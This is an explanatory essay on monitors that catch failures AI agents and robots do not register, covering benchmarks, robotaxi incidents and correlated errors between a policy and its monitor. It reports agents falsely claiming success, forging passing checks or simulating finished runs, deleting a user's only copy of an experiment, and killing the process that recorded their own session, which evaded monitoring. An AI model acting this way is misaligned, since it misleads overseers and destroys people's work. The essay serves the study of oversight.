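# Monitoring systems for failures an AI does not register: design, limits and cost

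## What a monitor is and what it has to be told

A monitor for an AI system is a separate mechanism that watches the system at work and raises an alarm when the system is failing. It is needed because a robot or software agent can get something wrong, fail to register it, and carry on as if it had succeeded. Engineers dealt with a simpler version of this problem long before machine learning. A watchdog timer restarts a computer when its program stops sending a regular signal, a safety interlock keeps a machine from running while its guard is open, and in the Simplex design a verified backup controller takes over from a more capable one. In each case, an engineer could list the signs of trouble in advance. Nobody can write a complete list for a robot that tidies kitchens, and this causes much of the difficulty in building monitors.

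### A lid left ajar

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put the lid on a storage box. It lowers the lid, presses, and lets go. One corner has caught on the rim, so the lid sits a centimetre open, but the robot reports that the task is done.

The AI system that chose those movements is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy can be a robot's controller or a language model that operates software. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, made up of steps. The robot's "done" is a self-report, which is the policy's statement about whether it succeeded. The open lid is an unregistered failure because the policy neither reported it nor acted on it.

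Robots do produce such reports. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 40 simulated manipulation tasks in which a robot agent ends each attempt with a "finish" command that requires it to state whether the task is complete and why. These statements are often wrong. Inspecting the result first does not always help. In one case from *OpenRUA* (2026), a robot that had to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket put in a can of tomatoes instead, checked that the basket held a can but not which can it was, and reported success.

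Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, give a formal definition of the mechanism that might catch this. Let $\tau_t$ stand for the observations and actions recorded up to step $t$. The monitor is a function $s$ that turns $\tau_t$ into a single number, a risk score, which is larger the less the run resembles a successful one. Given a threshold $\delta$, the alarm comes at

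$$T_\delta = \inf\{t : s(\tau_t) > \delta\},$$

the first step at which the score exceeds the threshold, or never if it does not. For the box, the score might be the width of the gap as a camera above the table measures it. Designers often add a little patience. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the score has to stay above the threshold for several consecutive frames, so that one noisy image does not set off the alarm.

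A monitor can take almost any input, including camera images, the text of an agent's reasoning, and the numbers inside the policy's neural network. Bhardwaj and colleagues use those internal numbers, but their system is still a monitor because a separately fitted formula turns the numbers into a score, and the score plays no part in choosing the next action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes systems that flag an anomaly and then either halt the agent or call in a human. Whoever installs the monitor has to choose between these responses, because an alarm alone does not repair anything.

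### Tests, confidence and rewards

People easily confuse a monitor with testing before deployment. Suppose the manufacturer had the robot close 1,000 boxes in a laboratory and it succeeded 970 times. A buyer can work out from this roughly how often to expect an open lid, but not whether tonight's box is closed. The laboratory may also differ from the kitchen. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, point out that developers mostly run such evaluations in controlled settings, and that an AI system may behave differently on identical inputs. (They use "monitoring" for nearly any measurement after release, which is a good deal wider than an alarm on a single run.)

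Model checking, a stricter kind of advance check, uses software to explore every possible execution of a mathematical model of the system. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, contrasts it with monitoring, which follows one execution as it unfolds and can work without a model. Because the monitor has only part of the record, Bollig allows it three verdicts: the requirement holds, the requirement fails, or the evidence so far is inconclusive. While the lid is still in the gripper, only the third is correct. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for robot policies, where run-time monitoring handles much larger systems but gives weaker guarantees.

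The policy's own confidence looks more like a monitor because it is also a number that changes during the run. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent outputs an action and a confidence between 0 and 1 at every step. The confidence should match the probability that the run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. One model produces both outputs from the same history, so if the robot misreads the camera image and takes the lid to be flat, the error affects both its next movement and its confidence.

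When measured, agents' confidence in their own work has been inaccurate. Halfway through the long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' mean confidence was 77%, but 31% of the runs succeeded. The direction of the error also varies between models. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents graded their own finished work. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself marks in the mid-90s on several runs that had scored below 50%, while Opus 5 mostly graded itself too low, typically by more than ten points. A correction designed for one of these models would therefore make the other's estimates less accurate.

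A reward signal is also a number, but it is used to change the policy, whereas a monitor leaves the policy as it is. During training, attempts that earn a high reward make similar behaviour more likely later. The same software can serve in either role. Robometer, a model that learned to judge task progress from robot videos, is a reward model, and Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested it as a monitor. Problems arise when one judge fills both roles for the same policy. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), advises against evaluating a finished policy with the learned judge that supplied its training reward, because training may have exploited the judge's errors. Its example is a policy that makes a cup look clean without cleaning it. A robot trained on the verdicts of an overhead camera could likewise end up setting lids down so that they look flat from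 above, and a monitor using the same camera and judge would pass every one of them.

### Telling the monitor what failure is

For the monitor to score anything, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Deciding this in advance is explicit supervision, which takes the form of a rule, a written policy or a set of labelled examples.

A rule is a condition that software can check directly. For the box, a rule might require the gap between lid and rim to be under two millimetres when the robot reports completion. Rules are exact and can catch conditions that the policy has overlooked. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) covers 63 failed robot episodes, and in 25 of them the model declared the task complete before the simulator's success check was met. In one, the model noted that a cube "appears centered on the target" and stopped while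 the gripper still held a bar. That run counts as a failure only because someone wrote into the check for pushing tasks that the gripper must be open at the end.

A written policy (here "policy" has its everyday meaning) states requirements in ordinary language, such as "close containers fully before putting them away." Ordinary software cannot test a box against that sentence, so the monitor uses a guard model, a language model that reads the rules alongside a record of behaviour and identifies which rules the behaviour broke. RoboGuard, one of the systems in the survey by Gao and colleagues, applies a related method to a robot's plans before the robot carries them out. A language model combines a general rule such as "do not harm anyone" with a description of the scene. If a person is standing in some part of the building, it derives a constraint that keeps the robot out of that part. Gao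 and colleagues add that the protection depends on complete rules and an accurate description. If a household policy covers containers but not drawers, a guard model has no basis for raising an alarm about a drawer.

To train a monitor on labelled examples, people supply recordings of runs marked as successes or failures, and a learning algorithm finds what distinguishes them. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained SAFE, a failure detector they used for comparison, on 300 successful and 300 failed runs. More detailed labels take more work. To test whether monitors responded at the right moment, the researchers went through 300 failed runs by hand and marked the step where each went wrong.

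An anticipated failure is a type of failure that someone has named before deployment. The line between anticipated and unanticipated failures is clear when a monitor uses a rule, but less clear when it learns from labelled examples. A detector trained on examples of lids caught on the rim might also respond to an upside-down lid, though nobody could rely on it to do so.

The alternative is a success-only monitor, which learns from successful runs and raises an alarm when a new run departs from them, so nobody has to anticipate specific failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues built one from 300 successful demonstrations, 50 for each of six tasks. It flags a run that falls behind the usual pace.

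This removes the need for a list of failures, but someone still has to say which runs succeeded. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) used only successful runs to set the alarm threshold for an agent that operates a desktop computer. They counted a run as successful if the benchmark's scoring program gave it at least 0.99 out of 1, so a run that earned most of the available credit could still count as a failure. A kitchen has no scoring program, and the easiest substitute would be the robot's own report. The numbers in *CURA* suggest that many such reports would be wrong. Of the 331 runs that ended with a claim of success, 64 had failed, so 19% of the "successes" chosen by self-report would have been failures. A monitor that learned from them would treat many failures, such as lids left open, as normal.

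### Scoring a monitor on 100 runs

Suppose the robot closes 100 boxes, and after each run a person inspects the lid and notes whether the monitor had raised an alarm.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid ajar (failed run) | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Lid closed (successful run) | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Recall is the share of failed runs on which the monitor raises an alarm, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs on which it raises one, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real failure, here 15 of 23, or 65%, and it falls as failures become rarer even if the other two figures stay the same. All three can be calculated this way only if nobody intervened. If the owner hears the alarm and presses the corner down, the run ends with a closed lid, but counting that alarm as false would be a mistake.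 Gao and colleagues make the same point about interventions in general and therefore ask for failure labels that do not depend on what happened after the alarm.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's self-reports. Kumar and colleagues recorded 361 runs, of which 290 succeeded and 71 failed. If every run that ended without a claim of success counts as an alarm, there were 30 alarms. Seven were failures (six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one), and 23 were successes in which the agent never said it had finished. That gives a recall of 10%, a false-alarm rate of 8% and a precision of 23%. Random alarms on the same runs would have had a precision of about 20%.

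Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate: the monitor catches more open lids but also stops the robot more often over closed ones. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. The 100 boxes give 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and if the failed run has the higher score in 1,360 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

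Because AUROC depends only on ranking, scores can be much too optimistic overall and still do well on it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had a second instance of the same model review each finished piece of code, on 100 programming tasks, and estimate the chance that it was correct. The estimates were much too high and also ranked the code poorly. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% when the true rate was 35%, with an AUROC of 0.58. Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% when the true rate was 22%, with an AUROC of 0.51. With only 100 tasks, even 0.58 is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Both models date from late 2025, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

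AUROC also doesn't measure how early a monitor reacts. Bhardwaj and colleagues score each run by the highest score the monitor gave at any step, so a monitor that reacts only at the last step can do as well as one that reacts at once. Warning time measures the steps or seconds from the alarm to the end of the run, or to the point of harm if there is one. If the corner catches at step 40, the alarm comes at step 42 and the robot reports completion at step 50, the warning time is eight steps, which may be enough to press the lid down. If the robot is going to tip the box on its side to shelve it, the harm comes when the contents fall out, and warning time is counted to that moment instead. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that what matters in practice is whether the alarm arrives while an effective intervention is still available, so eight steps don't help if they pass before the owner can reach the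 kitchen.

Average alarm times need to be read alongside recall. Bhardwaj and colleagues define mean detection time over the failed runs in which the alarm went off, so the average excludes failures the monitor missed. The monitor in *CURA* caught 42% of failures, and for those the alarm came a median of 31 steps before the end of the run.

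## What it means for an AI to miss its own failure

Most of the failed desktop runs in *CURA* ended with a false claim of success. Such a claim shows that the agent missed the failure, but not how. The agent may have seen nothing wrong, seen something odd and dismissed it, or recorded the problem and left it out of the final message. A monitor needs different evidence in each case.

### Unseen, explained away, unreported

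In the storage box example, a raised corner may look the same as a flat one if the robot's only camera points straight down. The robot then cannot see the fault, and the monitor needs a side camera, a force sensor or a person who checks. Sometimes the robot's own camera could have shown the fault, but the robot took no picture after letting go, so the monitor only has to take one.

Suppose the gripper stops a centimetre higher than it does on a closed box, and the robot's written reasoning explains the fault away by blaming a thick lid. The evidence is already in the log, so the monitor needs no extra sensor, but it does need its own estimate of where the gripper should stop. A guard model that read the robot's reasoning and accepted this explanation would pass the run too.

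A fault can also go unreported. The robot's notes record that a corner is up, but it shelves the box anyway and announces that the task is done. A monitor can catch this by comparing the announcement with the notes, which is fairly easy as long as the notes are complete. (A system that leaves things out in order to deceive may also falsify its notes, which is a different problem from unintended failure.)

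If a robot notices the box's raised corner, presses on it without success and reports that it couldn't close the box, it has registered the failure even though the box is still open. Noticing a failure is separate from repairing it, and agents often do one without the other.

Engineers cannot always tell these cases apart. A language-model agent's written reasoning gives some indication, though an agent can use information without mentioning it. A robot controller that turns images directly into movements leaves no such text, so an engineer who finds the open lid afterwards may be unable to tell whether the controller missed the fault or explained it away.

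### Robots and hidden traps

The clearest evidence of explaining away comes from LEAF, the robot benchmark by Xie and colleagues. Each of its 40 tasks contains a trap, a physical fact that the instruction leaves out and that defeats the obvious approach. One key turns in only one direction. One card is too thin to pinch until the robot slides it over the edge of a board. A transparent panel closes one side of a low table and appears in neither camera image, so the robot can detect it only by contact. Thirty-four tasks have a single trap and six chain several together. Each task has three variants, making 120 instances. The researchers ran two scripted controllers on every instance, one that accounted for the trap, which had to succeed, and one that did not, which had to fail.

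After every movement, the agent receives two camera images and the arm's position. It isn't told whether it succeeded until it calls "finish" or exhausts its budget, and it has up to three attempts. Of the six agents tested, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50% of instances, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol in 47.5% each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 27%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol in 7.5% each. Among these successes, 87% of GPT-6 Astra's and 68% of Opus 5.5's included an error that the agent corrected along the way, so the best agents notice many of their own errors.

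Agents did much worse on two tasks where the failure is hard to see. In Clear Cover, the agent sorts coloured cubes into two boxes, one of which has a nearly invisible lid. In Fit Container, transparent end caps make a phone longer than it looks, so the box that seems right is too short. Agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts at these tasks. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed an anomaly and treated it as normal. The agent had inspected the scene after it last released an object in only 14% of the false claims.

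The 85% comes from two tasks that the researchers singled out as visually subtle, with three instances each, so it is not a general rate. For the whole benchmark, they report a false-claim rate of 22% for GPT-6.1-Sol. Opus 5.5 helped label the false claims, including some of its own, though people reviewed the labels.

Xie and colleagues describe one Clear Cover instance in detail. In the first attempt, Opus 5.5 wrote a script that located the cubes by colour, released both blue ones above their box and reported success while they lay on the lid. The researchers then started a new copy, gave it the record of that attempt and told it only that the attempt had failed. The agent commanded the gripper to descend to 45 mm, but it stopped at 61 mm. The agent concluded that the cube had grazed the front wall, moved it inwards and tried again, and the gripper stopped at the same height. The agent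 then released the cube and concluded that it was resting on the floor of the box. Another copy, which had information about the lid, lowered an empty gripper, met resistance at 61 mm, pushed the lid off and completed the task.

The 16 mm shortfall was in the log, and a rule comparing the commanded height with the actual height could have raised an alarm before the release. But the rule would need to account for the depth of the box, because a cube that reaches the real floor can also stop the gripper early.

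When the researchers told Opus 5.5 to verify every goal condition, its success rate rose only from 0% to 13%, whereas telling it the hidden cause raised the rate to 88%. A wider comparison used eight tasks with deceptive geometry or physics. Some fresh agents knew only that the previous attempt had failed, which is about what they would learn from a bare alarm. They succeeded in 43% of runs for Opus 5.5 and 29% for GPT-6 Astra. Agents that also knew the cause succeeded in 93% and 71%, respectively. The gap is wide, though the samples are small (15 failed instances for one model and 14 for the other, each run twice).

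LEAF also contains faults that the agents could have seen if they had looked. On 13 tasks that track intermediate steps, later movements undid earlier work in 36% of Opus 5.5's attempts and about half of GPT-6 Astra's, for instance by knocking a block off its mark while closing a lid. Depending on the model, agents restored all the lost work in only 10% to 32% of those attempts. They seldom returned to a step after marking it complete. A monitor could expose such faults by comparing a new picture with the list of completed steps, and the agent can do some of this itself. When a prompt required GPT-6.1-Sol to recheck finished steps and probe surprising contacts, its rate of restoring lost steps rose from 25% to 60%, and its false-claim rate fell from 22% to 14%.

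### First mistakes in software runs

Agents that work in software leave a fuller record. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used such records to follow what happens after a mistake. They built a benchmark called TRAVERSE from a corpus of 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 are work at a computer terminal (which they call computer use), 565 are software engineering on real code repositories, and 102 are biological data analysis.

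Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision the agent committed to, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any route to a solution. Two people working independently agreed on which step was the first mistake with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of these runs. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged the error while reasoning. When an agent did notice its mistake, an error message had usually prompted it. Agents caught the mistake in about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken.

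In the runs closest to an unregistered failure, the agent never acknowledged its mistake, kept going and left the task unsolved. These make up 13.7% of runs with a first mistake. The share is well below 38.5% partly because many agents that overlooked a mistake still solved the task. These percentages exclude the 588 failed runs in which the annotators found no single decisive mistake. Language models, not people, judged whether an agent had noticed its mistake, and Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and noticing "directional" because the samples are smaller.

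Software-engineering agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. When a coding agent breaks something, a failing test can expose the error even if the agent overlooked it in its reasoning, and a passing test confirms the repair. Computer-use tasks offered less feedback of this kind. If this explanation is right, the test suite was already working as a monitor, with a standard for what the code should do. But the two kinds of task also differ in other ways, and the study did not run the same tasks with and without tests.

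Within each field, noticing a mistake made almost no difference by itself. Agents that noticed recovered at rates within two percentage points of those that did not. Pooling the fields makes noticing look harmful because most of it happened in computer use, where recovery was rare whether or not the agent noticed. An alarm that alerts a computer-use agent to a mistake it has already noticed would therefore add little unless it also halted the agent or brought in someone who could fix the problem.

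A monitor would have to catch errors early. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. Even so, about 84% of the failed runs in these two fields ended on a step labelled correct, so a monitor that checked only the last step would often find no error.

The corpus also has unreported faults. Some agents wrote placeholder results, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check. Each agent had produced the substitute itself, so the evidence was in its own record of the run.

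### A solved task and a lost experiment

In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space. It cleared the largest directory it could find and carried on, and the benchmark scored the task as solved. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost.

The agent had noticed the full disk and dealt with it, but it had not noticed that the directory mattered to someone, and the scoring program had no test for that either. In an audit of the whole corpus, a language model flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. Yet 54% of these actions were labelled as correct steps, because a mistake was defined as a step that leads away from a solution, and deleting someone's data need not do that. In another run, also scored as solved, the agent killed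 the process that was recording its own session, which would have cut off any monitor that relied on the recording.

Such cases were rare. Between 3 and 14 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. But these cases show that a task's score is too narrow a standard for failure, since the owner of the experiment would call that run a failure whatever the benchmark recorded.

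### A person under the car

Two cases from driving, both with official records, are harder to classify. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her, ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the driving software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" and pulled the car out of traffic when it should have kept it where it was.

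Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the crash from two investigation reports commissioned by Cruise, and advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the pedestrian some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. About two seconds into the movement, a front wheel began to spin because her body was holding the car back. The software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car to a halt, which it reached 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

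The car registered a collision, and later a problem with its own motion, but never a trapped person. The definition therefore works only once someone has specified which failure the car may have missed. If the failure is driving on with a person under the car, it was unseen, because the sensors had the evidence but the software never identified a person from it. The spinning wheel is closer to an anomaly that was detected but explained away.

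The wheel-slip check acted as a crude monitor, cutting the dragging short even though it had no representation of a pedestrian. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. No alarm to a person could have worked in a twentieth of a second, so the car would have had to wait by default. Koopman recommends a brief pause of this kind after any detected collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) puts the expected recurrence of a collision with a risk of serious injury at once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary road testing would be unlikely to reveal the fault.

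### Stopped school buses in Austin

In Austin, Texas, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. State law requires drivers to stop, and to remain stopped, while the bus displays its stop signals. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped for the bus, or began to, and then drove on too soon. The software had a rule for stopping, but it also had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, it sometimes treated the waiting car as impeding the bus, and this feature overrode the stopping rule.

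This failure resembles explaining away, since the software had the bus in view but reached the wrong conclusion about what to do. A monitor could have caught it by raising an alarm whenever the car moved past an extended stop arm, regardless of the software's reasoning.

The buses' stop-arm cameras made much the same check after the fact, by recording any vehicle that failed to stop. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's bus drivers had reported nothing, and staff found the violations when an incident in Atlanta led them to review the video. The federal investigation also started from outside the company, with media reports, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the file with which NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened it. Waymo says that its own field monitoring identified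 the first known event, which it dates to 22 September 2025, and that its engineers found the cause in October. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA later asked the company how it had learned of each incident and how it assesses whether its cars obey the signals on buses.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The Austin school district counted 19 school bus violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have received the new software. That delay cannot explain violations after 17 November, and School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports a total of 24 by mid-January.

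One of the January cases had a different cause, an error by the remote worker who was supposed to catch the car's mistakes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a car that stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. On the bus's video this would look much like the autumn violations, but a change to the priority rule could not have prevented it.

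### Breaking a rule the system does not have

We cannot tell from the Austin cars whether a system can miss a failure when it has no concept of the rule it broke, because Waymo's software had a rule for stopped school buses. If a delivery robot's designers had never considered school buses, the robot could roll past an extended stop arm and nothing in its software would represent this as a mistake.

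One objection is that a robot cannot miss what it had no capacity to notice. On this view the oversight belongs to the designers, and calling it the robot's unregistered failure draws attention away from them. The objection also has a practical side, because if any standard will do, anyone can turn a success into a failure afterwards by inventing a rule.

For monitoring, it still seems better to count the failure even if the policy could not have noticed it, since the children crossing the road are in the same danger either way. The designers can still be held responsible. To avoid inventing rules afterwards, the standard has to exist independently of the run, in a law, in the instruction, or in what the people affected would plainly have said if asked beforehand. The Texas statute clearly meets this requirement. The lost experiment is a less clear case because nobody had written down that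 the directory was off limits, but there is little doubt what its owner would have said. Other cases have no clear answer. If an agent reorganises a shared folder in a way that one colleague likes and another dislikes, somebody has to decide whether that was a failure before a monitor can look for it.

The objection identifies a real limit on monitors. If a policy lacks the concept needed to recognize a problem, its confidence and written reasoning are unlikely to reveal that problem, so a monitor that uses only those will probably miss it. Someone has to supply an outside standard for what counts as failure, or the monitor has to rely on a side effect, as Cruise's car did with its spinning wheel. A side effect can trigger an alarm without identifying what is wrong, so the response may be wrong. Cruise's software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car gradually for another three seconds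 while the pedestrian was still under it.

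## What a monitor must know that the AI does not

A monitor is useful mainly when it uses different evidence from the AI it checks. The wheel-slip check in Cruise's car helped because it relied on wheel speed rather than the camera images in which the software had failed to identify a person. A second copy of the software, given the same images, would presumably have failed in the same way.

### Same data, same errors

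When a policy overlooks a failure, it has compared its data about the run with some standard for how things should look and detected no problem. A monitor with the same data, standard and errors will miss the failure too, so it must differ from the policy in at least one of these to catch it. For the storage box, a side camera supplies different data, and a rule about how high the gripper should stop on a closed box supplies a different standard. A separately trained model given the policy's own camera image may make different errors.

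The argument also applies to unreported faults. A monitor that compares the robot's announcement with its notes has no more data than the robot, but it applies a standard that the robot's policy did not.

A monitor's extra data or standard must help distinguish failing runs from successful ones, not just differ from the policy's. An alarm that sounds at random on 90% of runs misses only 10% of failures, and its misses are unrelated to the policy's, but it also sounds on 90% of successful runs.

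### Asking the same model a different question

One objection is that checking can be much easier than doing. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 works. Putting a lid on a box takes planning and fine control, but one good look may be enough to judge whether the lid lies flat. So even an identical copy of the policy could be a useful monitor if it were asked a different question.

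This is true within limits and consistent with the argument above, because a model that answers a different question can make different errors. In LEAF, a prompt to recheck finished steps made one agent restore more of its lost work. But checking is easier only when the data contain the answer and the checker knows what to look for. A checker cannot find a gap in an overhead image if the gap is visible only from the side. On LEAF's hidden-lid problem, telling the agent to verify every goal condition helped far less than telling it about the hidden cause.

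*Last Step Matters* includes a more direct test, with agents that answer hard research questions by searching the web. Normally the agent attached a confidence to each search or page visit. In one variant, the researchers instead sent the record so far to the same model in a separate call and asked for the probability that the current path would lead to the correct answer. With the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two benchmarks, the separate call's predictions, like the agent's own confidence, were poor early in the run and much better at the end. The objection gives no reason to expect a gain there, because predicting whether a half-finished search will succeed is no easier than searching.

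A designer can also run the same model several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. The researchers ran each task eight times and tried ten measures of disagreement. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, the best measure had an AUROC of 0.844, below the 0.915 of the agent's stated confidence at the end of a single run. On a set of expert-level academic questions, disagreement did better than stated confidence, 0.822 to 0.744. Reruns can therefore improve on stated confidence, but they take eight times the computation, and they give no warning during the run because they need finished answers.

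### How often both miss

The value of a monitor depends on how far its misses overlap with the policy's. Let $p_A$ be the share of failures that the policy misses and $p_B$ the share that the monitor misses. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two, which is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same failures. The share of failures that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

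The first term is the result under independence. The second is the covariance, which equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. (A yes-or-no event with probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.)

Suppose the AI and its monitor each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, 1% of failures (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 4.5 percentage points (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9), so 5.5% get past both.

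If a policy and its monitor each miss 100 out of 1,000 failures, and 55 of those are the same failures, the monitor has a recall of 90% but catches only 45 of the 100 failures that the policy missed. The other 855 failures it catches are ones the policy had already noticed. Recall over all failures can therefore make a monitor look much better than it is at its main job, so a designer should measure recall separately on the failures the policy does not register.

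Negative correlation is even better than independence. In the same example, a correlation of about −0.11 would reduce joint misses to zero. A monitor built around the policy's known blind spots can approach this, even if it is mediocre elsewhere.

Engineers relied on independence long before they had language models to monitor. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Some systems used only two versions and treated disagreement as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for long enough. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

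*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that independence would predict.

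One pair in the published counts is especially striking. A version from Virginia failed 323 times and a version from California failed 936 times. The California version failed on every one of the 323 cases that defeated the Virginia version, where chance would have produced less than one shared failure. Yet the correlation between the two works out at only about 0.59, because the California version also had several hundred failures of its own. As a check on the Virginia program, it would have been right on 99.9% of all cases and wrong whenever it mattered. (The two may have produced different wrong outputs, and then a comparison would still have exposed a problem. Knight and Leveson counted only whether both failed.)

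About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which ones. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

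*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI coding agents, using the same specification. Agents from several companies wrote 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average and a majority vote of three failed 131 times, while 68% of the possible trios never failed. Redundancy can therefore keep a good deal of its practical benefit even when correlated failures remove much of the theoretical benefit.

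Nobody can directly measure the correlation between failures in systems that hardly ever fail. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in a trillion runs, and no test campaign is long enough to check that. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates.

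### Separately trained models

A monitor built on another company's model may still share many of the AI's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random picks. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42% against 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

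A model that grades another model's work can miss errors that both make. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The judge marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a measure that removes the agreement due to accuracy alone. (Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions.) Across 130 models, mistakes overlapped more as accuracy rose. When Qwen2.5-72B marked free-text answers, it accepted 71% from a smaller model in its own family and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% to 41%. They add that similarity may matter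 even on tasks where checking a solution is easier than producing one, because a judge may favour solutions written in a style like its own.

Both studies mostly use multiple-choice questions and models that are now well out of date. They are good evidence that separately trained models can make the same errors, but weaker evidence of how much current agents' errors overlap on long tasks.

*Last Step Matters* reports a small experiment on such a task. GLM-4.7 searched for answers to BrowseComp questions while GLM-5.1, a later model from the same developer, acted as the monitor. At each point, the monitor was given only the record so far and rated the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. The AUROCs of the monitor's ratings and of GLM-4.7's stated confidence are as follows.

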